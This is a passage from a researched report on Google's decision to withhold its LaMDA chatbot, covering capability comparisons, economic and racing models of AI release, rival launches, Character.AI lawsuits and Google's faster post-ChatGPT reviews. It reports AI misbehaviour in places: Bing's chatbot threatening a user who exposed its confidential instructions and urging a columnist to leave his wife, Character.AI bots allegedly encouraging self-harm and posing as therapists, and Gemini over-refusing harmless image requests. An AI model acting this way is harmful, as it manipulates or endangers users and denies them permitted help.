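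The base model already had much of the ability. On a fuller set of the general-knowledge questions, the untuned model answered 18.4% correctly with no examples and 55.1% when given ten. FLAN answered 55.0% correctly with no examples. Fine-tuning had mostly taught the model how to interpret questions. It took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores, while the original training took eight weeks on 1,024 chips.

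FLAN still fell short of ChatGPT. Its training tasks came from academic datasets, and many called for only a short answer or a choice from a list. To test this kind of training, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN data and compared it with InstructGPT on requests from OpenAI's own customers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that raters preferred InstructGPT's output 78% of the time. OpenAI had an interest in this result, and the requests came from users of its products, but those requests are closer than academic reading tests to everyday uses such as rewriting a letter.

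FLAN also accepted at most 1,024 tokens of input, perhaps 750 words, which was enough for a letter to a landlord but not for a report. Wei and colleagues left summarising out of their tests because most of the documents were too long.

### PaLM, Flan-PaLM and Sparrow

Most of the gap in the underlying model disappears when PaLM is compared instead of LaMDA. Google trained PaLM's 540 billion parameters on 780 billion tokens, including source code, books and conversations. By the same rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, seven times as many as LaMDA. PaLM and code-davinci-002 were roughly level in the tests by Wang and colleagues. PaLM scored 56.5% on GSM8K against code-davinci-002's 60.1%, but 79.0% against 75.8% on the simpler word problems and 85.2% against 83.6% on the harder science questions.

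Google was still improving PaLM in the weeks before ChatGPT came out. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022), a little further training raised PaLM's average on 21 difficult tasks from 64.3% to 67.7%, though its score on one logic task fell. That October, Google also presented Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on instructions, as FLAN had been, but with far more tasks. *POSQA* reports that Flan-T5, a smaller relative, was fine-tuned on 1,836 tasks.

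DeepMind had meanwhile trained its chatbot, Sparrow, with RLHF. According to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Sparrow could search Google and base its reply on an extract from a page it found. The user could see the extract beside the reply. LaMDA instead drafted a reply first and then looked for support.

Between them, Google and DeepMind had a model about as strong as OpenAI's, a method for teaching it to follow instructions, experience with RLHF, and two chatbots that could search, but nobody had combined these in a product that outsiders could use. Doing so would not have been simple, because the RLHF work belonged to a separate laboratory, PaLM had about four times as many parameters as LaMDA and would have cost more to run, and instruction data from academic datasets would not have shown what the public wanted to ask.

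LaMDA is the right comparison with ChatGPT for judging what Google withheld, because it was the chatbot that De Freitas and Shazeer wanted to release. This combination is fairer for judging what Google could have built by late 2022 if its executives had wanted a public chatbot. By that comparison, Google was behind in turning research into something people could use, but not in the research itself. It had less reason to hurry because it did not plan to release the result.

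### What Bard's scores show

Bard gave outsiders their first chance to test a descendant of LaMDA in open conversation, but it is poor evidence about the full model because it launched in March 2023 on what *adaptMLLM* (2024) calls a "lightweight version" of LaMDA. Pichai called this version a "souped-up Civic". Unlike ChatGPT, Bard could not write computer code at launch, as *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Evolution of Digital Education* (2023) notes.

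Pichai told the Hard Fork podcast at the end of March that Bard would soon move to more capable PaLM models, and by Google's developer conference in May it was running on PaLM 2. *Chatbots put to the test in math and logic problems* (2023), a comparison from that month, already lists code among the things Bard could write.

Several groups of doctors and researchers gave Bard and ChatGPT the same examination questions in 2023. *Comparing the Performance of Popular Large Language Models* used 163 sample questions from American medical examiners, and *Performance evaluation of ChatGPT, GPT-4, and Bard on the official board examination* used 103 questions for Japanese radiologists. *Advancing Medical Education* used more than 1,000 questions on ear, nose and throat medicine, and also cites another team's results for neurosurgery. The scores are percentages:

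| Examination | Bard | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American medical sample questions | 75.5 | 82.2 | 100 |
| Japanese radiology | 38.8 | 40.8 | 65.0 |
| Ear, nose and throat | 61.7 | 55.3 | 78.7 |
| Neurosurgery | 44.2 | 62.4 | 82.6 |

The middle column is the relevant one because GPT-4 did not come out until March 2023. Bard was well behind in neurosurgery and slightly ahead in ear, nose and throat medicine. The differences in the first two tests were not statistically significant, but this does not mean the chatbots were equally good. With only 103 questions, each radiology score had a margin of error of about ten points either way.

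Google kept the name Bard when it changed the underlying model, so a Bard score is evidence about LaMDA only if it comes from Bard's first few weeks. The change of model may be one reason the results differ so much, and the different test questions may be another.

Even an early Bard score would be weak evidence about the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, because some abilities almost disappear in small models. In the chain-of-thought tests by Wei and colleagues, LaMDA was prompted with worked examples, and the 8-billion-parameter version solved 1.6% of the GSM8K problems while the 137-billion-parameter version solved 14.3%. In the FLAN experiments, training on instructions improved performance on unfamiliar tasks for models with 68 billion parameters or more but reduced it for those with 8 billion or fewer. If Bard's first model was anywhere near that small, it could have been a weak assistant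 even though the full LaMDA was promising.

Judging LaMDA by Bard could also overestimate LaMDA's late-2022 abilities in some ways. By March 2023 Google had seen how people used ChatGPT and had spent several months preparing Bard for the same kinds of request, preparation that LaMDA had not had in late 2022.

### People who said LaMDA was as good

Kantrowitz wrote in October 2023 that Google had an "equal — and perhaps better" version of ChatGPT before OpenAI released its own. The description introduced an interview with Nemade, but the words are Kantrowitz's. Nemade had left Google months before ChatGPT came out, and before PaLM and newer OpenAI models changed the standard. Nemade's experience is good evidence that the chatbot was impressive for its time, but it can't establish that LaMDA equalled ChatGPT.

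Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later became head of Microsoft's AI business, made a similar claim. "LaMDA was genuinely ChatGPT before ChatGPT," he said on a podcast, according to ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*. He called it the first properly conversational large language model and said he and others had been "desperate" to ship it. Suleyman knew the system, and Google thanked him in the LaMDA paper. But he had co-founded a rival company, Inflection AI, several months before ChatGPT appeared, so he too was comparing ChatGPT with a system he remembered. He had also argued for launching LaMDA, and that advice looks better if the system was good.

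Suleyman also said that about half of the people at Google were "brutal skeptics" who thought LaMDA would never be safe, would always hallucinate and would "undermine our search business". The last objection is unusually direct testimony that people inside Google worried about search when they discussed a launch, though he did not say whether they included the executives who made the decision. ChatGPT hallucinated too, so the sceptics' complaint about hallucination doesn't show that LaMDA was the worse chatbot.

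Google's own executives have claimed less. Pichai has described the internal system as an early, more toxic version of ChatGPT, which suggests that Google's system came first but not that it was as good. Suleyman's remark is also easier to accept as a claim about timing, since Google had a chatbot that could talk about almost anything well before most people had seen one.

LaMDA had one advantage over ChatGPT in November 2022 because it could look up a current fact, such as the price of Ford shares, and link to its source, while ChatGPT could not search the web at launch. Employees who chatted with LaMDA over lunch would have noticed how well it held a conversation. They would have been less likely to learn how well it handled homework or long documents, which were among the uses that soon made ChatGPT popular.

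## Why did smaller companies release what Google held back, and what followed?

Smaller companies had less to lose than Google and more to gain, and any one of them could release a chatbot without the others' agreement. OpenAI released ChatGPT partly because its executives feared that a rival would launch first. Anthropic had a chatbot months earlier but held it back. Microsoft was a software giant, but it had so little of the search market that it could act like a newcomer there. Character.AI, the company that LaMDA's builders founded, opened to the public before ChatGPT did. Families later sued it over the deaths and injuries of children, and it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. No court has decided whether its chatbots caused those harms.

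### What an incumbent gains by launching

Economists distinguish an incumbent, which has an established business to protect, from an entrant, which does not. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, treats a company's incentive to innovate as the difference between what it would earn with the new product and what it would earn without it. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that this difference can be small for a company already doing well.

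Suppose an incumbent earns 100 from search. Adding a chatbot would raise its total to only 120, because the chatbot would take over some of the searches that carry advertising. The incumbent would gain 20, while an entrant that goes from 0 to 60 would gain 60. If a launch costs each of them 40 in computing, lawsuits and bad publicity, only the entrant should launch. This is Arrow's replacement effect, so called because the incumbent's new product partly replaces its old one.

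Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that the incumbent's 100 may not be safe. Suppose that an entrant's launch would cut the incumbent's profit to 50. If the incumbent could keep the entrant out by moving first, it would have 120 instead of 50, a gain of 70, which is more than the entrant's 60. The incumbent has the stronger incentive whenever

profit without a rival > incumbent's profit after entry + entrant's profit

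Here 120 is more than 50 + 60. The condition often holds because competition lowers prices, so two rivals together earn less than one company would alone.

Gilbert and Newbery's argument works best where the first mover can patent an innovation and shut others out. Google could not have shut OpenAI out by launching Meena, and it had already published the Transformer. Jennifer Reinganum added another qualification in 1983, that an incumbent has less reason to hurry when nobody knows when an innovation will arrive, because it keeps earning its old profits in the meantime. *Sequential innovation, patent policy, and the dynamics of the replacement effect* places the three results in one line of research on whether market leaders keep their lead.

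Together they fit Google's behaviour rather well, but so does fear for its reputation. The theory therefore shows only that a profit-seeking incumbent could have acted as Google did.

### When any one developer can decide

Arrow's argument is about money. A separate argument applies even to developers who care only about the public good. Suppose that five of them have similar chatbots, and each independently has a 20% chance of judging a release worthwhile. The chance that at least one releases is

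1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that when each member of a group acts on personal judgment, the group acts more often than it should. The developer who acts is usually the one with the most optimistic estimate, which is more likely than the others to be too optimistic. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this with an auction, where the winner may well have overpaid because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

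Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which each developer would give weight to what the others think before acting alone. To bring the chance that anyone releases back down to 20%, each of the five developers would have to release only about 4% of the time.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that developers who understand the problem can make this correction themselves. But they would need to know how many others faced the same choice, and Google's executives in 2021 could only guess. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that acting without everyone's consent has usually turned out well, and notes that even Bostrom and colleagues found little support for their principle in history. This objection is serious for chatbots, which many people evidently find useful. The chance of release is 67% whether release is a mistake or a benefit,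 so if it is a benefit, having five developers who might release makes that benefit more likely than having one.

The calculation also assumes that the developers decide independently. Real ones watch each other, and one launch makes the next more likely.

### When developers race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this kind of pressure in *Racing to the Precipice*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model, in which several firms compete to build a very powerful AI. Each firm has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The firm with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that the world avoids a disaster.

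A firm's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the enmity between firms, or how much each minds losing.

Suppose all the firms know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety s. The runner-up could overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, and its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ. If it stays behind, its payoff is (1 − e) × s. It is content to stay behind only if

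(1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ ÷ e

So the leader's safety can be no higher than its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Doubling the lead cuts that chance to 20%. More competitors raise the risk because they shrink the typical lead. If the capabilities of n firms are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best firm's average lead is 1 ÷ (n + 1), which is a third with two firms and a sixth with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that firms could become more dangerous if they knew more about each other's capabilities.

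*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep racing when the risk is low but not when it is high. In the model, hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. People in experiments seem less cautious than the firms in that model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the unsafe option in every version of a simulated race, including one in which the risk to themselves could reach 90%.

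The racing model was not designed for chatbots, but the direction of the effect still applies, because a developer that is afraid of coming second has a reason to cut its testing short. The model fits chatbots less well in other respects, since nobody wins a chatbot launch outright and the harm falls on particular users, not on the whole world at once.

### OpenAI and the research preview

In mid-November 2022, OpenAI's staff were preparing to release GPT-4 early the next year. Executives then told them to release a chatbot within about two weeks, using the older, weaker GPT-3.5, The New York Times reported in February 2023. Some executives worried that another company would launch a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. They also thought the public's reactions to the old model could help them improve the new one. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI employees had heard rumours of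 a chatbot at Anthropic.

OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview, telling users to expect faults and asking them to report any they found. The label also kept expectations low inside the company. According to The Atlantic, employees bet on how many people would use the chatbot in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users in five days. Members of the team told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that they had not considered ChatGPT a great advance, because outside developers had been able to use much of the same technology for months.

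That earlier access made the launch a smaller step for OpenAI than it would have been for Google, which had no paying customers for LaMDA. OpenAI's customers had already been sending its models all sorts of requests through its programming interface, so the company had some idea of how people would use and misuse them.

Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when ChatGPT launched, said on a podcast in May 2024 that nobody had told the board in advance and that its members learned of the launch on Twitter. Toner was an opponent of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. She had voted to remove him in November 2023 and left the board soon afterwards. But her account fits with the staff's belief that they were releasing something minor. OpenAI's board was supposed to put the public interest ahead of profit. On Toner's account, it had no chance to weigh the most consequential launch in the company's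 history, whereas LaMDA went through eleven reviews and was still not released to the public.

OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-4 than with the weaker model it hurried out. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023.

OpenAI has also faced lawsuits over ChatGPT, which is a general-purpose chatbot rather than a companion app. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged their son. OpenAI denied responsibility.

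### Anthropic's unreleased Claude

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In March 2023, the company wrote that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic released Claude that March, explaining that the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed.

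This was close to the reasoning in the racing model. If a launch pushes rivals to hurry, a developer can reduce the danger by not launching first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Time in 2024 that the decision was probably right, though not clear-cut.

Anthropic does not fit Arrow's theory well. It had no old business to protect and much to gain from a popular product, so on commercial grounds it should have launched. That it held back suggests that leaders' beliefs can outweigh commercial incentives, at least for some months.

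Most of the evidence for Anthropic's motives comes from the company itself, which benefits from a reputation for caution. In an outside assessment in October 2023, Toner and two co-authors treated Anthropic's delay as a costly signal, meaning an action that makes a promise more believable because the company gives something up by taking it. Toner was on the board of Anthropic's main rival at the time and had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic.

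The delay did little to protect the public, because ChatGPT appeared a few months later. If The Atlantic's report is right, Anthropic's chatbot contributed to the rush even while it was private, because rumours of it worried OpenAI.

### Microsoft and Bing

Microsoft had a large software business, an established name and a bad experience with its own chatbot, Tay. But its Bing search engine had only about 3% of the world market, while Google had more than 90%.

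To illustrate Arrow's argument, suppose that each percentage point of the search market earns a profit of 1, and that chatbots halve that profit because written answers cost more and leave less room for advertisements. A company with 90 points would lose 45. A company with three points would lose only 1.5, and could make that up by winning three more points. When Microsoft launched its chatbot, it told investors that each additional point of the search advertising market was worth about $2 billion in revenue. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the Financial Times that profits from search were a bonus for Microsoft, whereas Google had to defend all of its own.

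Microsoft opened the new Bing on 7 February 2023 to people who joined a waitlist. It could search the web and ran on a model from OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested heavily. Within days, users were publishing alarming conversations with its chatbot. The chatbot argued with one person about what year it was and threatened a student who had published its confidential instructions. In a two-hour conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

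Microsoft found that the chatbot tended to go wrong in long conversations, of roughly 15 questions or more. On 17 February it limited each conversation to five questions, but began to relax the limit within days. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, told Roose that nobody could have discovered such problems in a laboratory. That claim served Microsoft's interests, but it has some merit, because Google's AI Test Kitchen was too restricted to have uncovered the same fault.

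There is no sign that the episode did Microsoft much harm, but the company also gained little of Google's business. StatCounter estimated that Bing had about 3.4% of the search market in January 2024, up less than a percentage point from before.

### Character.AI

De Freitas and Shazeer opened Character.AI to the public on the web almost a year after founding the company and shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of its role-playing chatbots, called "Characters", imitate celebrities or fictional people. Little more than a year after its founding, the company had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The Kentucky Attorney General, who later sued the company, said it had more than 20 million monthly users.

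Many of Character.AI's users were young. Employees worried about the chatbots' effects on children before Google licensed the technology in 2024, according to The Information's *Before Google's $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup, a Stark Warning on Safety*. In September 2024, Character.AI's interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told staff that user growth had slowed partly because students were going back to school.

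In May 2023 Google began supplying Character Technologies with computing power and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. Early in 2024 it reportedly warned the startup that it might remove its app from the Google Play store over the safety of teenagers, according to Insurance Journal's *Teen’s Suicide Turns Mother Against Google, AI Chatbot Startup* (2025). That August Google agreed to the $2.7 billion deal, which gave it a non-exclusive licence to the startup's language model. Google had refused to release LaMDA, which the startup's two founders had helped build before leaving. They now returned to Google with about 30 other employees, as Futurism's *On Deaf Ears* reported.

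### The deaths and injuries alleged

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google that October. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out her account in its *Order* (2025) and assumed it was true to decide whether the case could go ahead.

Garcia alleged that Sewell started using the app in April 2023 and within a couple of months could not stop. He talked mostly to characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He withdrew from his family and gave up basketball. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder. Sewell exchanged messages with one of the characters moments before his death.

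Her lawyers blamed the app's design as well as what the chatbots wrote. They said that the app did not check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and that many characters insisted they were real people. Some characters claimed to be licensed therapists. *Character ai google wrongful death lawsuit* (2024) reports that the lawyers also quoted Shazeer's remark about large companies and "brand risk" and his wish to "maximally accelerate" the technology.

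In December 2024 lawyers sued in Texas on behalf of two more minors. Several chatbots had encouraged one of them, called J.F. in the suit, to harm himself, according to *A.F., on behalf of J.F. v. Character Technologies*, a summary by Tech Justice Law, one of the groups that brought the case. The chatbots also allegedly suggested that violence against his parents could be justified after they limited his screen time. Other families sued in Colorado and New York.

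These are accusations, and the link between the app and the harm would have been hard to prove. Sewell had been struggling with his mental health, and a jury would have had to consider what might have happened without the chatbots. Lawsuits are also a poor guide to how common such harm is. They leave out families who never saw the conversations or chose not to sue, and they may include cases in which the app made no difference.

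### What the filings say Google knew

Garcia's lawyers argued that Google had recognised the danger before Character.AI existed. They alleged that Character.AI's founders asked to release LaMDA in 2021, that Google refused on safety and fairness grounds, and that its internal reports had shown the model was defective. They also alleged that the founders set up Character.AI to get round Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand, and that they began work on it before leaving Google.

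Google has confirmed that it refused a wider release, but the claim about internal reports is less well supported. The main warning that the court quoted, that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text, draws on *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a public paper about language models in general. The paper shows that people at Google understood the risk, but not that the company had examined LaMDA and concluded that it would endanger teenagers.

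Google also had a good argument that, whatever it thought of LaMDA in 2021, it or Character AI could have fixed the faults later. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the court could not consider evidence of such fixes at that stage, but that the evidence might have changed the outcome later.

Google denied any responsibility for the app, telling the court that its roles as investor, cloud provider and former employer were "far too tenuously connected" to the alleged harm. After the court let the suit proceed, Google said that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that it had not created or designed any part of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

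### The ruling of May 2025

On 21 May 2025 the court dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but allowed all the other claims to continue.

The defendants had argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protected the chatbots' words as speech. The court accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech. But it was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a language model's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words a model strings together express anything.

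The court also had to decide whether an app is a product, since Florida's strict rules on defective goods apply only to products. It decided that Garcia could sue under those rules over the app's design, such as a missing age check, but not over the ideas that a character expressed.

The court said Google would not be liable merely because Character.AI used methods similar to LaMDA's that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and supplied specialised computing without which there would have been no product. If that was true, the court said, Google could be liable as the maker of a component and for knowingly helping to distribute a defective product.

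| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Google refused to release LaMDA, citing safety and fairness | Alleged in the suit; Google has separately confirmed that it barred a wider release |
| Google's internal reports showed that LaMDA was defective | Alleged, never tested at trial |
| Google first built the model behind Character.AI | Alleged; Google denied creating any part of the app |
| Character.AI caused Sewell Setzer's death | Alleged, never tested at trial |
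| An app can count as a product if the claim concerns its design | Ruled by the district court in this case |
| Garcia could sue Google as a component maker and for aiding the startup | Ruled, assuming that the allegations were true |
| A chatbot's output is protected speech | Left undecided |

### Settlements, limits on minors and bankruptcy

In January 2026, Google, Character Technologies and the founders agreed to settle with Garcia before the evidence reached a jury. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finish the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas on terms that were not immediately public, KEYT reported. Neither company admitted liability, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's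 *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*.

By then Character.AI had added messages directing users to mental health services and had announced, in October 2025, that it would stop people under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots, though they could still make stories and videos. It later brought in age verification and stricter filters, and some adult users complained that the characters had become dull, according to 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character.ai Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like*.

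Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Its finances suggest that lawsuits were only part of the trouble. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), relaying 404 Media's account of a court declaration, reports that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025. Its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month, about half of what it spent on computing alone. Google could have covered such losses with its advertising revenue.

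On 2 December Character.ai announced the winning bids in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs offered more than $32 million for the platform, and Disney offered $20 million for assets including a licence to some of the technology. The sale excludes the accounts of users under 18. The court was due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December.

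### Was Google's caution prudent?

Google's researchers had warned that people might confide in a convincing chatbot and treat it as a person, and Garcia described something very similar. If her account was even roughly accurate, the concern was sound, and executives who cited safety in 2021 were pointing to a real problem.

But Character.AI differed from LaMDA in that it offered romantic role-play, let children use it, and depended on people wanting to come back to the same characters. Google could have released a plainer chatbot to adults only, with a limit on the length of conversations, and the lawsuits are little evidence of how that would have gone. ChatGPT and Bing are closer comparisons. Both suggest that a general chatbot could survive its early faults, although some harms, such as those alleged in the Raine family's suit, took years to come to light.

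Google's tests would not have settled the matter either, because they did not measure whether users came to depend on LaMDA. Executives were right to be wary of harms they could not yet measure, but they made those harms harder to study by refusing access to outside researchers.

Google's later conduct weakens its claim to have acted on principle. It supplied the startup with computing power in 2023, reportedly raised concerns about teenagers early in 2024, and signed the licensing deal months later. Helping the startup's product reach the public makes it harder for Google to present its own earlier restraint as protecting them, even though a company can consistently decline to sell a risky product and still do business with one that sells it.

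### Did one company's restraint protect anyone?

Google's refusal to release LaMDA spared anyone the chatbot would have misled or upset, but it did much less to keep similar chatbots from the public. Google had published the basic methods and could not stop its engineers from resigning. Two who left had a rival product online within a year of founding their company. Anthropic's restraint caused an even shorter delay.

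Delaying a release can still be useful if the developer uses the time well. Anthropic used Claude for safety research before its release, and OpenAI spent months reducing GPT-4's faults before releasing it. Google spent part of its delay improving LaMDA.

Outside pressure protected children on Character.AI more than Google's caution did. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for minors only after families had sued and senators and state officials had begun asking questions. This was three years after the app opened to the public and more than a year and a half after Sewell Setzer's death. The restriction covered only that app, so teenagers could still talk to other chatbots.

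## How did Google's release practice change after ChatGPT?

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google moved staff onto new AI products, sped up its reviews and decided to accept more risk. It opened Bard to the public in March 2023, although two of its reviewers had recommended blocking it. Over the next two years, Google released an image generator that drew racially diverse Nazis, search answers that recommended eating rocks, and a leading model whose safety card it published three weeks late. It fixed or withdrew the faulty features after release, and its business kept growing. By November 2026 it was releasing a new model about every two weeks. Google still tests its models before release, but it no longer holds chatbots back because they give false or offensive answers.

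### The code red

In December 2022, Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. They had obtained a memo and an audio recording about Sundar Pichai's meetings on AI strategy. Google was reassigning people from research, Trust and Safety (the department that deals with abuse of its services) and other groups to develop and release AI products before its May conference.

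Pichai denied part of this on the Hard Fork podcast the following March. "I did not issue a code red," he said, though he accepted that other people had probably sent emails saying there was one. He also said he was asking teams to move with urgency. His denial was about who used the phrase, not about the reassignments.

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had left their daily roles in 2019. At Pichai's invitation, they returned for several meetings and approved plans to put chatbot features into Search, according to a second New York Times report, carried by Khaleej Times. Google meant to unveil more than 20 AI products during 2023. One was a third version of AI Test Kitchen, so Google was still preparing limited tests like those it had run before ChatGPT.

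### Faster reviews and lower pass marks

Less than two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council met. This panel of executives had ruled in 2021 that no large language model should launch without a full review. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the members that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI, and he asked them to handle AI projects faster. Some of the executives replied that they would keep to their safety standards. Jen Gennai, who ran the team that carried out the AI Principles reviews, later told her staff that Walker had said to the executives, "This is the company priority". Her account comes from a recording described in *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times article reprinted by Communications Today.

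Google also set up a "Green Lane" that pressed reviewers to approve AI products more quickly. According to a slide presentation that the Times saw, Google would find ways for product teams to review their own work and would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. The priorities for the planned search chatbot included factual accuracy and safety. For some other products, Google would only try to curb hateful or misleading output, for example by blocking certain words. The slides listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks. They also showed that Google's tools for detecting hateful, sexual or violent text performed worse than OpenAI said its own did.

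*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal, reports that Gennai told reviewers in December that they might have to compromise. Google scored products in several categories to judge whether they were ready. Child safety still required 100%, but on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might do instead of 99%. If the score is the percentage of tests passed, the lower threshold would allow 15 to 20 times as many failures.

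Pichai told Hard Fork that the Green Lane was about removing bottlenecks in a large company and that Google's commitment to safety was "unwavering". A company can speed up reviews without lowering its standards for approval, but Gennai's remarks indicate that Google was prepared to lower its standards as well.

### The telescope error

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023 with an advertisement in which someone asked what to tell a nine-year-old about the James Webb Space Telescope's discoveries. Bard's answer included the false claim that the telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, just before Google presented its AI plans at an event in Paris. Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% that day, cutting the company's value by about $100 billion.

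Investors were probably reacting to more than the factual error. Microsoft had shown its new Bing the day before, and the Paris event gave them little sign that Google could match it. Microsoft's demonstration also contained mistakes, including misstated figures from a clothing company's accounts, but hardly anyone noticed for almost a week, and its shares did not fall in the same way. Alphabet's shares had made up the loss by May.

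The mistake shows how hurried the launch was. Google had chosen the question and the answer for its advertisement, and a quick search would have exposed the error. The company said the episode showed the need for rigorous testing. It had invited outside testers that week, and Pichai soon asked employees to spend a few hours each trying Bard.

Their reports were often alarming. One employee called Bard "a pathological liar". Another said its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February someone posted an internal message that read "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed it, and many of them agreed that Bard got simple facts badly wrong. Other employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing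 chatbots.

When Google opened Bard's waitlist on 21 March, it limited the length of conversations and put a "Google it" button beside the answers so people could check them, Liedtke reported that day. In April, Pichai said on television that hallucinations were "expected" because nobody in the field had solved the problem, according to Fortune (2023). In May, Google dropped the waitlist and opened Bard in more than 180 countries and territories.

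Google called Bard an experiment. Employees told Bloomberg that the company's leaders thought the public might forgive a product's faults if it carried that label. The label was accurate, since Google did not yet know how people would use Bard.

### What happened to Bard's risk assessment

In March two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking Bard's launch. They believed Bard was not ready despite its safeguards. People familiar with the matter told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks.

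Gennai disputed this. She told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the document. Because Bard was an experiment, she said, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. In a statement to Bloomberg, she said she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided on "a limited experimental launch" with continuing training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

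These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A document can list more risks and still describe them as less serious. Gennai's explanation also implies that the reviewers did recommend against the launch, since otherwise she would have had no reason to say that the recommendation was outside their role. Google also normally sent difficult cases to executives. The important uncertainty is whether those executives knew that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch. If Gennai removed the recommendation and nobody told them, they made the decision without a fact they would surely have wanted.

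They may well have gone ahead anyway. Walker had already told some of the company's most senior executives that releasing AI was the priority, and safety and ethics staff told Bloomberg that managers had instructed them not to get in the way of generative AI products. Two employees also said that product ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary outside Google Cloud and a few sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. Google's spokesman replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and the company was still investing in the teams that applied its Principles.

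Most of the critics were unnamed, and they may have described unfairly an argument they had lost. But Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former employees and read internal messages, and the Times separately reported the same intervention by Gennai. Google confirmed there had been a debate and said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of it.

### The pictures Google withdrew

On 1 February 2024 Google added an image generator to Bard, which it renamed Gemini a week later. Some users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 got pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-style uniforms. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people. On 22 February Google stopped it from generating pictures of people.

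Prabhakar Raghavan, then in charge of Search, explained the fault in a blog post the next day. Google had adjusted the generator to show a range of people, but had not made exceptions for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and treated some harmless requests as sensitive. Google had withheld its earlier generator, Imagen, because its pictures were biased. The later version it released included a correction for that bias, which caused the new fault.

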